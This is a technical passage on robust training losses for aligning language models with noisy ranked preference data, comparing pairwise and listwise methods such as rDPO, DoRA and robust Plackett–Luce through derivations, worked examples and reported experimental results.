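Suppose a developer splits the ranking A, B, C, D into six pairs and assumes that each label may be wrong independently of the others. Each label can be right or reversed, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns. Four responses have only 24 rankings, so the other 40 patterns contain cycles. Reversing only the A–D label, for example, puts A above B, B above D, and D above A. With eight responses, there are 28 pairs and more than 268 million patterns, but only 40,320 rankings.

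If each pairwise label had an independent 10 per cent chance of being reversed, about a quarter of four-response lists would contain a cycle. Pairs taken from a complete ranking never form a cycle, so independent flips cannot have produced their errors.

The independence assumption also makes some plausible mistakes look almost impossible. Moving D from last place to first reverses A–D, B–D and C–D and leaves the other three pairs alone. Independent flips at 10 per cent would produce exactly this pattern with probability

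$$0.1^3 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.0007,$$

or about once in 1,400 lists. A reward model with a bias towards confident advice might make the same mistake whenever a response recommends a hot iron.

### Correcting for flipped labels

rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, tolerates linked errors better than these numbers suggest. Its correction is unbiased for each pair, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are linked. Suppose a fifth of the lists carry a completely random ranking. Every pair then has a flip rate of 10 per cent, and rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ remains unbiased for the total loss over all six pairs.

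The correction fails when some pairs are mislabelled more often than others. Suppose a labeller wrongly puts D first in a tenth of the lists but otherwise preserves the order, so only the pairs that include D contain errors. Applied to each pair separately, rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ turns a true preference of 73 per cent for A over B into 79 per cent, and a true preference of 88 per cent for A over C into 98 per cent. A lower $\varepsilon$ would reduce this distortion but correct the pairs with D too little.

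Correcting the ranking as a whole requires the probability $T(\sigma \to \tau)$ that a true ranking $\sigma$ becomes a recorded ranking $\tau$. The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ must average to the clean loss for every true ranking:

$$\sum_\tau T(\sigma \to \tau)\,\tilde\ell(\tau) = \ell(\sigma).$$

For a pair, $T$ is a 2 × 2 table that depends on one flip rate, and solving the equations gives rDPO. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so $T$ is a 24 × 24 table. Each row adds up to 1, which leaves 552 probabilities to estimate, usually from a dataset with one ranking per list. For eight responses, the table has about 1.6 billion entries.

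A strong assumption can shrink the table to one number. If a share $p$ of the lists have a uniformly random ranking, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(\tau) = \frac{\ell(\tau) - p\,\bar\ell}{1-p},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over all 24 rankings. With two responses and $p = 2\varepsilon$, this is exactly rDPO. But the assumption makes a complete reversal as likely as a swap of two neighbours, which is a poor description of how people handle near-ties.

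cDPO, which softens each label, has another difficulty. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its target margin is 2.2 for every pair. The A–C margin is the sum of the A–B and B–C margins, so all three cannot equal 2.2. When cDPO trains on all six pairs from the single ranking A, B, C, D, the margins between neighbours settle at about 1.2 to 1.3 and the A–D margin at 3.9. The model then gives the opposite label a probability of more than 20 per cent for neighbours and 2 per cent for A–D. That may be a sensible allocation, since people confuse neighbours more often than extremes, but it is not the uniform 10 per cent that the developer chose.

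The worst-case pair loss carries over to lists without trouble. If $L(\sigma)$ is the total DPO loss on all the pairs in a ranking $\sigma$, and $\sigma^*$ is the recorded ranking, then

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\ell(m) + \rho \max(m,0)\big] = (1-\rho)\,L(\sigma^*) + \rho\,\max_\sigma L(\sigma).$$

The adversary can flip each pair separately on the left side but must choose a complete ranking on the right. The two sides are equal because the adversary does the most damage by labelling every pair against the model's current preference. This reverses the model's order, which still gives a valid ranking. The robust listwise loss of Wu and colleagues applies the same kind of worst case to the Plackett–Luce model, where the correction does not separate into pairs.

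### Reweighting a whole list

Dr. DPO and KLDPO can treat a list as a single example by using the Plackett–Luce loss in place of the DPO loss. All comparisons in the list then share one weight. The table shows these weights relative to that of the correctly ranked list, when the model's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −2 and each method's setting is 1.

| Recorded ranking | Wrong pairs | Plackett–Luce loss | Dr. DPO weight | KLDPO weight |
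|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 2.90 | 1/7 | 7 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 5.14 | 1/70 | 70 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 7.58 | 1/800 | 800 |

In the second row, Dr. DPO removes most of the weight from five correct comparisons to suppress one wrong one. KLDPO keeps the correct comparisons but multiplies the influence of the mistake along with them. Total-variation DPO has a milder form of the same problem because it moves a fixed amount of weight to the highest-loss lists.

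Splitting the lists into pairs first largely solves this problem for Dr. DPO, which can then keep the correct pairs in a ranking and give the wrong ones little weight. For the ranking D, A, B, C, the weights of the correct pairs are proportional to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73, and those of the wrong pairs to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12.

List length also affects the weights, regardless of label quality. Before training, when all implicit scores are zero, a list of $K$ responses has a Plackett–Luce loss of $\log K!$, which is 0.69 for a pair and 3.18 for a list of four. In a dataset with both, Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 1$ would start by giving each pair 12 times the weight of each four-response list, and KLDPO at $\tau = 1$ would do the reverse.

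Changing the group shares or the mix of prompts is even less suited to handling ranking errors, because it can change how much a list counts but not the recorded order of its responses.

### Errors at the top and bottom

An error at the top of a Plackett–Luce ranking affects every response because the first choice is made from the full list. When the recorded ranking wrongly puts D first, that choice pushes D's score up with a strength of 0.99 and pushes A, B and C down with strengths of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.09. The later choices, A from the remaining three and B from the last two, are still correct. Swapping C and D at the bottom affects only the final choice, which does not involve A or B.

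The damage an error does depends on more than the number of responses it affects. In the table of rankings, moving A to last place raises the loss by 6.7, while moving D to first place raises it by 4.2, although both moves reverse three pairs. D reaches first place through one wrong choice, whereas A reaches last place only after another response is chosen over it three times, and each time the loss pushes A's score down.

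The all-pairs loss treats the two mistakes more alike. When D is ranked first, the three wrong pairs push it up with a total strength of 2.8, and when A is ranked last, they push it down with 2.6. The figures for Plackett–Luce are 0.99 and 2.5. Training on the whole list with Plackett–Luce therefore already limits the harm from ranking a bad response first, but it offers little protection when a labeller ranks a good one last.

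### DoRA and the source of the responses

DoRA ("distribution-aware optimization for robust alignment") is the main earlier robust method that its developers tested on lists. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it for datasets that mix responses people prefer with responses generated by other models. The trained model should match the distribution of the preferred responses, but training on the mixture may teach it quirks of the synthetic ones.

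The method first trains classifiers to estimate the probability $c_j$ that response $j$ comes from the target distribution. It uses the preferred responses in the original dataset as positive examples and the others as negative ones. It then combines the estimates for the $n$ responses in a list into a calibration term. Leaving out constants for the sizes and shares of the sources, this term is

$$\tilde h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{c_j}{1 - c_j + 1/n}.$$

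The ratio $c/(1-c)$ estimates how much more common a response is in the target distribution than in its own source. The extra $1/n$ keeps the ratio from becoming very large when a classifier is nearly certain. A list with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a calibration term of 1.0, while a list with 0.1 for every response has a term of 0.09.

DoRA multiplies each list's loss by its calibration term before applying a KL worst case to a batch of $N$ lists:

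$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoRA}} = \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\tilde h_i \ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

If every calibration term were 1, this would give the same weights as KLDPO with temperature $\lambda$. A smaller term reduces the extra weight that a high loss adds. At $\lambda = 1$, a list with a loss of 5.14 has 70 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.90 if both calibration terms are 1. If the first list's term is 0.2 instead, it has about a quarter of the second list's weight.

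This protects against unsuitable responses but does not identify a wrong ranking of suitable ones. The rankings A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C contain the same four texts, so the classifiers have no basis for giving them different calibration terms. If the term is 1 for both, DoRA gives the wrong ranking the full 70 times the weight. DoRA therefore remains a dataset-level method even though its examples are lists.

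For the listwise tests, Zhu and colleagues added two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each original pair, making lists of four. They combined DoRA with three losses: Plackett–Luce DPO, RRHF (which compares all pairs in a list) and LIRE (another listwise method). The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by GPT-4o. Each cell shows the percentage without DoRA, then with it.

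| Loss | HH, Mistral-7B | HH, Llama-8B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 75.0 → 78.0 | 81.0 → 82.5 | 53.3 → 55.3 | 54.5 → 59.0 |
| RRHF | 76.5 → 79.8 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 70.0 → 72.0 | 70.8 → 74.0 |
| LIRE | 72.8 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 84.5 | 82.5 → 81.0 | 82.5 → 83.8 |

DoRA improved 11 of the 12 results, usually by a few points. The table has no error bars, but the reported variation in the paper's pairwise experiments was about one to two points, so the smaller gains could be noise.

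On an expanded version of UltraFeedback, DoRA slightly lowered the Plackett–Luce model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, from 18.8 to 18.3 per cent. It raised LIRE's score from 28.7 to 31.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers work less well on UltraFeedback because its preferred responses come from several models, which violates the assumption of a single target source. This is a serious restriction for a listwise method, because combining responses from several models is a common way to build lists.

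The calibration term seems to make the worst-case weighting safer. With Mistral on HH, KL weighting alone reduced LIRE's win rate from 72.8 to 65.0 per cent, calibration alone raised it to 80.8, and the two together raised it to 84.0. For Plackett–Luce DPO, the win rate was 75.0 per cent with the original loss, 76.0 with KL weighting alone, 74.5 with calibration alone and 78.0 with both.

DoRA was less clearly ahead on the original HH pairs. With Mistral, rDPO had the higher win rate, at 77.8 per cent to DoRA's 75.4, while DoRA led by 75.4 to 74.2 with Llama. None of the listwise experiments kept the responses fixed and corrupted their ranking, so they did not test the kind of error described above.

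### The case for splitting lists into pairs

A developer who splits lists into pairs can use existing DPO code and choose among the established robust losses. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that splitting the lists need not reduce performance much, since equally weighted pairs matched or beat Plackett–Luce on all three of their datasets.

Pairs also require weaker assumptions about how people choose. Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair in a list, but a population can follow Bradley–Terry on every pair without following Plackett–Luce. Suppose 88 per cent of annotators prefer soaking the shirt (A) to a dry cleaner (C), and the developer adds a reworded copy of A. The other 12 per cent still prefer C to both versions of A, so C should come first in 12 per cent of rankings. With scores of 2 for both versions of A and 0 for C, Bradley–Terry gives the correct preference for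 each pair, but Plackett–Luce gives C only a 6 per cent chance of coming first. Lists of responses sampled from one model are likely to contain many near-copies.

Mild ranking errors do little damage when lists are split into pairwise comparisons. If a tenth of four-response lists have one swapped pair of neighbours, fewer than 2 per cent of the comparisons are wrong. Training only on the best response against the worst avoids even those mistakes. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, swapping A and B changes the training pair from A–D to B–D, swapping C and D changes it to A–C, and swapping B and C leaves it unchanged, so the label is correct in every case. However, the developer discards the other five comparisons, which may contain useful information.

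Even a large labelling error may not reverse what the model learns. If a labeller wrongly puts D first in a tenth of the lists, the share that rank C above D falls from 88 to 79 per cent. On that pair alone, D would overtake C only if the error affected more than 43 per cent of the lists. This calculation assumes many rankings of the same or similar answers. A model that memorises one bad ranking can learn three wrong comparisons from it, even if the ranking is split into pairs.

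## Robust Plackett–Luce: uncertainty about the ranking of a fixed list

When a labeller ranks the laundry answers wrongly, the error is only in their order, not in the prompt or the answers. Wu and colleagues built a robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss for this case. Their adversary cannot change the prompt or the candidate list, but it may move up to a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking of the same responses. The loss is meant to handle annotators who contradict themselves, responses that are nearly tied, ratings too coarse to separate the responses, and reward models that make mistakes.

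Robust Plackett–Luce applies the allowance to each list separately, so the adversary may alter every list by the same share, whether the answers are nearly tied or one is clearly bad. In total-variation DPO, the adversary has one budget for the whole dataset and can concentrate it on a few examples.

### From the ambiguity set to the loss

A dataset normally holds one ranking per list, so the recorded distribution gives that ranking, $\sigma^*$, a probability of 1. Let $P$ be any other distribution over the $K!$ possible rankings. Its total variation distance from the recorded distribution is

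$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(1-P(\sigma^*)\big) + \sum_{\sigma \ne \sigma^*} P(\sigma)\Big] = 1 - P(\sigma^*).$$

The distance is therefore the total probability that $P$ assigns to rankings other than the recorded one, and the ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution that assigns the recorded ranking a probability of at least $1-\rho$.

Suppose the adversary moves a probability of $q$. It does most damage by giving all of it to the ranking with the highest loss, which makes the expected loss

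$$\ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^*) + q\,\Big[\max_\sigma \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma) - \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^*)\Big].$$

The bracket cannot be negative, because the recorded ranking is one of those over which the maximum runs. The adversary therefore uses its whole allowance, $q = \rho$, and the robust loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^*) + \rho\,\max_\sigma \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma).$$

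This formula is exact for any model that gives each response a score.

### Finding the worst ranking by sorting

Computing the maximum directly requires a search over every ranking, and ten responses can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the responses once is enough, because the worst ranking lists them from the lowest current score to the highest, the reverse of the model's own order.

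For the proof, split the Plackett–Luce loss into two sums, writing $g_{\sigma_i}$ for the implicit score of the response in place $i$:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma) = -\sum_{i=1}^K g_{\sigma_i} + \sum_{i=1}^K \log \sum_{j=i}^K e^{g_{\sigma_j}}.$$

The first sum adds up the same scores in every ranking, so only the second sum can change with the ranking. Its $i$-th term covers the responses still available at the $i$-th choice.

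Take a ranking with two neighbours in places $t$ and $t+1$, the first with a score of $a$ and the second with a lower score of $b$. Let $R$ be the sum of $e^{g}$ over the responses that come after both of them. Now swap the two. At every choice up to place $t$, both responses are available before and after the swap, so those terms stay the same. From place $t+2$ onwards, both are gone either way. The only term that changes is the one for place $t+1$:

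$$\log\big(e^{b} + R\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \log\big(e^{a} + R\big).$$

Since $a > b$, the swap raises the loss. Any ranking that does not run from lowest to highest score has at least one pair of neighbours with the higher score first, so swapping them raises its loss. The ascending order must therefore have the highest loss. Swapping two equal scores doesn't change the loss, so tied responses can go in either order.

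The result fits the usual interpretation of the model. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) explains that Plackett–Luce assigns low probability to orders that put high-scoring items at the bottom, and the ascending order puts them as low as possible.

Sorting $K$ scores takes on the order of $K \log K$ operations. For lists of four, a computer could check all 24 rankings almost as easily, so the theorem matters more for longer lists. In either case, most of the computation in training goes into producing the scores with a language model. The ordinary loss already uses these scores, and the robust loss uses the same ones in a different order.

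### A worked example with three answers

Leave out the hot iron and suppose that the model gives answers A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the recorded ranking is A, B, C, the two real choices contribute

$$\log(e^2+e^1+e^0) - 2 = 0.408 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(e^1+e^0) - 1 = 0.313,$$

for a loss of 0.721. The worst ranking is C, B, A. Its choices contribute 2.408 and 1.313, for a loss of 3.721. With $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is

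$$0.9 \times 0.721 + 0.1 \times 3.721 = 1.021.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for all six rankings an annotator might have recorded, with the model's scores unchanged. The correction is the amount the robust loss adds to the ordinary loss.

| Recorded ranking | Plackett–Luce loss | Correction at $\rho = 0.1$ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.721 | 0.300 | 1.021 |
| B, A, C | 1.535 | 0.219 | 1.753 |
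| A, C, B | 1.721 | 0.200 | 1.921 |
| C, A, B | 2.721 | 0.100 | 2.821 |
| B, C, A | 3.535 | 0.019 | 3.553 |
| C, B, A | 3.721 | 0 | 3.721 |

In this example, the swaps used in the proof change the order from A, B, C to A, C, B, then to C, A, B, and finally to C, B, A. Each swap puts a lower-scored item in front of a higher-scored one and, in this example, raises the loss by exactly 1.

### Two responses, and why three are different

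When $K = 2$, the only alternative to the recorded ranking is its reverse. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the robust loss becomes

$$\ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0),$$

which is the worst-case pair loss from earlier.

With three responses, one might expect the correction to be a sum of such terms, one for each pair. In the example, the margins of the three pairs are 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 4, but the gap between the worst loss and the recorded one is only 3. For any three scores $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3$ in the recorded order, the gap is

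$$(s_1 - s_3) + \log\frac{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}},$$

while the sum of the pairwise margins is $2(s_1 - s_3)$. The middle score affects the first quantity and drops out of the second. If A stays at 2 and C at 0, the gap is 2.57 when B is level with A, 3 when B is halfway between them, and 3.43 when B is level with C. The pairwise sum is 4 each time, so multiplying it by a constant cannot reproduce the listwise correction.

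The gap widens as B's score falls because the Plackett–Luce loss depends on which items remain at each choice. In the recorded ranking, B is chosen over C, but in the worst ranking it is chosen over A, which is much less likely when B's score is low.

### What the correction restrains

In the table of six rankings, the correction is largest when the model agrees with the label and shrinks as the label looks more doubtful. It vanishes when the label is the exact reverse of the model's order, because the recorded ranking is then already the worst one and the adversary cannot choose a worse one.

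A list recorded as C, B, A therefore keeps its full weight in training, although it contradicts the model's order on every comparison. Dr. DPO at its default setting would give that list a twentieth of the weight of one recorded as A, B, C. The gradient of the robust loss is always $1-\rho$ times the gradient for the recorded ranking plus $\rho$ times the gradient for the reverse of the model's order. In effect, the model trains on data in which a share $\rho$ of each label contradicts its current ranking.

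When the label agrees with the model, this weakens the update. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the ranking A, B, C, the ordinary loss pushes A's score up with strength 0.33 and C's down with strength 0.36. At $\rho = 0.1$ these strengths fall to 0.16 and 0.23. As the scores spread apart, the two parts of the gradient eventually balance and the scores stop moving. If the model can fit this one list freely, A ends up 1.59 above B, and B 2.29 above C. Under the ordinary loss, both gaps would grow for as long as training continued.

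The same limit protects the model when it memorises a wrong ranking, but it is loose for the responses at the two ends of the list. If the memorised ranking is C, B, A, then C settles 3.88 above A, so the model prefers C to A with a probability of 98 per cent. With only two responses, $\rho = 0.1$ would have limited this probability to 90 per cent.

Before the model reaches that limit, the correction can slightly worsen the effect of a labelling mistake. If answers A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −2, and a labeller wrongly records the ranking as D, A, B, C, the ordinary loss pushes D up with a strength of 0.99 and A down with a strength of 0.32. The robust loss pushes D up just as hard, because the worst ranking also begins with D, the lowest-scoring answer. It pushes A down harder, with a strength of 0.50 at $\rho = 0.1$. The robust loss doesn't soften this update, so any benefit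 has to come from restraining confident scores over the whole of training.

When the labels are right, the restraint also removes correct distinctions between responses, starting at the top of the list. For the recorded ranking A, B, C, the best scores for A and B become equal at $\rho = 0.4$, while C is still 0.69 below them. At any radius of 0.56 or more, all three scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the list. That threshold is 0.59 for four responses and 0.5 for a pair. At $\rho = 1$, the loss no longer depends on the recorded ranking. Wu and colleagues mostly use radii between 0.02 and 0.1, and in their sweeps ranking performance falls to about chance at $\rho = 0.7$.

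The top scores merge first because the adversary always ranks the highest-scoring response last, where the Plackett–Luce loss penalises a high score most.

The parameter $\rho$ is also not an estimate of the error rate. The robust loss adds a multiple of the largest loss over all rankings, whereas the corrected loss in the previous section subtracts a multiple of the average loss to undo random errors. Like cDPO, the robust loss moves the model further towards indifference.

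### Near-ties and complete reversals

Wu and colleagues give near-ties as one of the main reasons for doubting a ranking. An annotator who cannot decide between B and C may record them in either order, but is unlikely to put the dry cleaner first and the best advice last. The total variation ball, however, counts every wrong ranking as equally far from the recorded one. Swapping two neighbours therefore uses as much of the allowance as reversing the whole list, and the adversary always chooses the reversal.

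One alternative would limit the average number of swaps between neighbouring answers that the adversary can make. This gives a Wasserstein ball with the number of swaps as its distance. In the three-answer example, reversing the list takes three swaps and raises the loss by 3, or 1 per swap. Moving A to the bottom takes two swaps and raises the loss by 2.81, or 1.41 per swap, so an adversary with a tight limit would prefer it.

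Such a set would describe careless annotators better, but it would be less convenient to use. The adversary's best choice would depend on the recorded ranking as well as the scores, so sorting the scores would no longer be enough to find it. Wu and colleagues leave richer ambiguity sets and radii that adapt to the data for future work. A radius that depended on the list would also help, since a developer could allow more doubt about four similar answers than about a list with one obvious failure.

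### Convergence when the lists are fixed

The decomposition and the sorting theorem hold for any model that scores responses. The guarantees about training need the log-linear assumption described earlier, in which training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on fixed features. Wu and colleagues also assume a finite set of possible responses, and features and weights of bounded length.

Under these assumptions, every implicit score is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant. In any direction, the curvature of each choice's term in the Plackett–Luce loss equals the variance of the features in that direction under the model's probabilities for that choice, so it is never negative. The loss for each ranking is therefore convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which training could get stuck. The larger of two convex functions is also convex, as is a weighted sum of convex functions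 with positive weights, so the robust loss is convex too.

The robust loss does have kinks. When two responses have the same score, the worst ranking is about to change and the slope jumps. Training can use the slope on either side, and the standard theory for such methods gives the following result. If the features have length at most 1 and the weights at most $B$, then after $T$ steps the expected gap between the loss of the averaged weights and the lowest possible robust loss is at most about

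$$\frac{4BK}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The number of steps needed to bring the gap below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each step can use a small batch of fixed size, so the total number of sampled lists grows at the same rate, and halving the gap takes four times as many lists. For lists of four, a gap of 0.1 requires 25,600 steps when $B = 1$ and 2.56 million when $B = 10$. Doubling the length of the lists quadruples both figures.

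The radius $\rho$ does not appear in the bound, because the gradient for the worst ranking has the same limit on its size as the gradient for the recorded one. The robust loss therefore has the same guaranteed rate of convergence as the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, which is the case $\rho = 0$.

That is more informative about the method than the comparison with the $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate for total-variation DPO in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, which addresses a different problem. Wu and colleagues add that a rate faster than theirs would need further assumptions, such as ones that stop the worst ranking from changing during training.

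The theorem concerns how close training comes to the lowest robust loss. It does not bound the distance between the resulting model and people's true rankings. Like the other log-linear results, it does not cover real language models.

### Convergence when the model writes the lists

In online training, the current model writes the $K$ responses and a labeller ranks them. As in SAIL, this adds a part to the gradient, here the third:

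$$(1-\rho)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^*) + \rho\,\nabla \ell_{\text{PL}}(\sigma_{\text{worst}}) + \ell_{\text{rob}}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid x).$$

The last part makes lists with a high robust loss less likely to appear again. It also makes the average loss non-convex, because the weights in the average depend on $\theta$, although the loss on each list is still convex.

With $K = 2$, this setting is close to Li and colleagues' robust version of SAIL, but the penalties differ. Their adversary shifts the labeller's probabilities, so the penalty is $\rho$ times the size of the margin. Wu and colleagues draw a label first and let the adversary alter it. On average, this multiplies the penalty by the probability that the labeller agrees with the model. If the model prefers A to B by a margin of 1 and the labeller agrees 73 per cent of the time, the average penalty is $0.73\rho$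 instead of $\rho$. Wu and colleagues' adversary is weaker, but it has the advantage that any radius up to 1 gives valid probabilities.

Without convexity, Wu and colleagues prove only near-stationarity. The result uses a smoothed version of the loss called the Moreau envelope:

$$F_\lambda(\theta) = \min_u \Big\{ F(u) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert u - \theta \rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $F$ is the robust online loss, restricted to the permitted weights. A small slope in the envelope at $\theta$ means that the loss is nearly flat at some point close to $\theta$, but the slope at $\theta$ itself may still be large. For example, $|x|$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.01$, but with $\lambda = 1$ its envelope has a slope of only 0.01 there, because the minimum is so close. Li and colleagues, whose theorem has the same form, note that finding the nearby flat point means solving another optimisation problem,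 which can take a lot of computation.

The number of steps needed to bring the expected squared slope of the envelope below $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{K^6\,(\log K + D)^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

for features of length at most 1 and weights that stay within a distance $D$ of the reference model's. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ looks like the rate for fixed lists, but $\varepsilon$ now measures a squared slope rather than an excess loss, so the two rates are not comparable.

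The sixth power of $K$ has two sources. The third part of the gradient multiplies the loss on a list by the gradient of the list's log-probability. Both can grow in proportion to $K$, so the square of their product can grow as $K^4$. The remaining $K^2$ comes from the limit on how sharply the average loss can curve downwards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the length of the lists therefore multiplies the bound by 64.

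The bound describes how the difficulty grows, but it is far too pessimistic to use for planning. With $D = 1$, an initial gap of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the full formula gives about 26 billion steps for pairs and 2.8 trillion for lists of four, whereas Wu and colleagues trained each of their online models in about three hours.

Their formulas use log-ratios without the factor $\beta$, and an appendix converts the constants for the usual scores, which include it. The conversion multiplies the limit on downward curvature by $\beta^2$, which makes the limit too small. Scaling the scores by $\beta$ shrinks the gradient of the loss but doesn't affect how quickly the model's own responses change with $\theta$. For lists of four with $\beta = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, their formula gives a limit of 1.5, while repeating their proof with the scaled scores gives 38. The rate in $\varepsilon$ stays the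 same, but with a larger constant.

Wu and colleagues derive the bounds they need from the Plackett–Luce formula and the log-linear model, rather than assuming a smooth loss as Li and colleagues do for SAIL. Their proof also covers exact ties, which occur when the model writes the same response twice in a list. A fixed rule for ordering tied responses is enough, because every worst ranking gives a valid direction for the update.

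## Pairwise and listwise robustness tested side by side

Wu and colleagues compared robust Plackett–Luce with the plain version, DPO and two robust pairwise methods. In the offline tests, they trained models on fixed lists after corrupting some rankings. In the online tests, the model generated the responses and a reward model ranked them.

### Two ways to corrupt a ranking

The offline lists were UltraFeedback's sets of four responses. The main models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. After training, each model scored the four responses to every test prompt. Wu and colleagues then compared the resulting order with the dataset's ranking, which they left uncorrupted.

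They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with KLDPO's temperature τ. For a list of $K$ responses,

$$\tau_{\text{Kendall}} = \frac{(\text{pairs in the same order}) - (\text{pairs in the opposite order})}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings score 1, exact reversals score −1, and random orders average 0. If the true order of the laundry answers is A, B, C, D, a model that ranks them A, C, B, D gets five pairs right and one wrong, and scores 0.67. The order D, A, B, C gets three pairs right and three wrong, and scores 0. Without ties, an average of 0.3 means the model orders 65 per cent of pairs correctly.

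*Near-tie* corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest dataset scores. This reverses one of the six pairwise comparisons, and introduces no error if the two scores are equal. *Top-rank* corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place, which reverses up to three comparisons. Wu and colleagues applied each kind to either 40 per cent or all of the training rankings.

### Results on fixed lists

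The table gives Kendall's τ on the uncorrupted test rankings:

| Model | Training rankings | DPO | Total-variation DPO | KLDPO | Plain Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B | Near-tie, all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
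| 0.6B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B | Top-rank, all | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B | Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 8B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B | Near-tie, all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
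| 8B | Top-rank, all | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss beat plain Plackett–Luce in all eight corrupted conditions, but in six of them the gain was 0.018 or less. The two larger gains came when every training ranking had the wrong response on top. In that case, the robust loss raised the 8B model's score from 0.103 to 0.146, or about one extra correct comparison for every eight lists. Corruption had lowered the plain method's score by 0.259, so the robust loss recovered about a sixth of the drop.

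Several results count against the method. On clean rankings it lowered the 8B model's score from 0.362 to 0.347 and the 0.6B model's from 0.288 to 0.276. Doubling the radius to 0.10 made the method worse than plain Plackett–Luce in nine of the ten rows, including the hardest 8B test, where it scored 0.076. For the 0.6B model, KLDPO did best when 40 per cent of the top ranks were wrong, and ordinary DPO did best on clean rankings.

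The robust loss did worse than plain Plackett–Luce on clean rankings, but not on RewardBench, the benchmark of response pairs that Mandal and colleagues also used. There, it raised the 0.6B model's average from 61.2 to 62.6 per cent, while the 8B model averaged 62.0 per cent with either loss.

### The gain from lists and the gain from robustness

The difference between DPO and robust Plackett–Luce combines two changes. The next table separates them, using $\rho = 0.05$:

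| Training rankings | 0.6B: from DPO to plain Plackett–Luce | 0.6B: from plain to robust | 8B: from DPO to plain Plackett–Luce | 8B: from plain to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.010 | −0.012 | +0.046 | −0.015 |
| Near-tie, 40% | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.057 | +0.008 |
| Near-tie, all | −0.017 | +0.018 | +0.041 | +0.005 |
| Top-rank, 40% | −0.001 | +0.008 | +0.019 | +0.008 |
| Top-rank, all | +0.083 | +0.035 | +0.064 | +0.043 |

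For the 8B model, most of the advantage over DPO came from using the whole list, but lists noticeably helped the 0.6B model only when every top rank was wrong.

Even this gain may not come from the Plackett–Luce loss. DPO used only a chosen and a rejected response from each ranking, so it also had less information to learn from. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, D and the corrupted one is D, A, B, C. The full list still correctly ranks A above B and B above C. A pair with D as the chosen response is wrong whichever response it rejects, and DPO has no correct comparison from the same list to offset the error.

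Training DPO on all six pairs from each list would separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of the Plackett–Luce loss, but Wu and colleagues do not report this test. Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that equally weighted pairs matched or beat Plackett–Luce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs gave better results than Plackett–Luce on the same feedback and used less computation. It also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry to small changes when preferences are almost certain.

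### A small effect measured with a lot of noise

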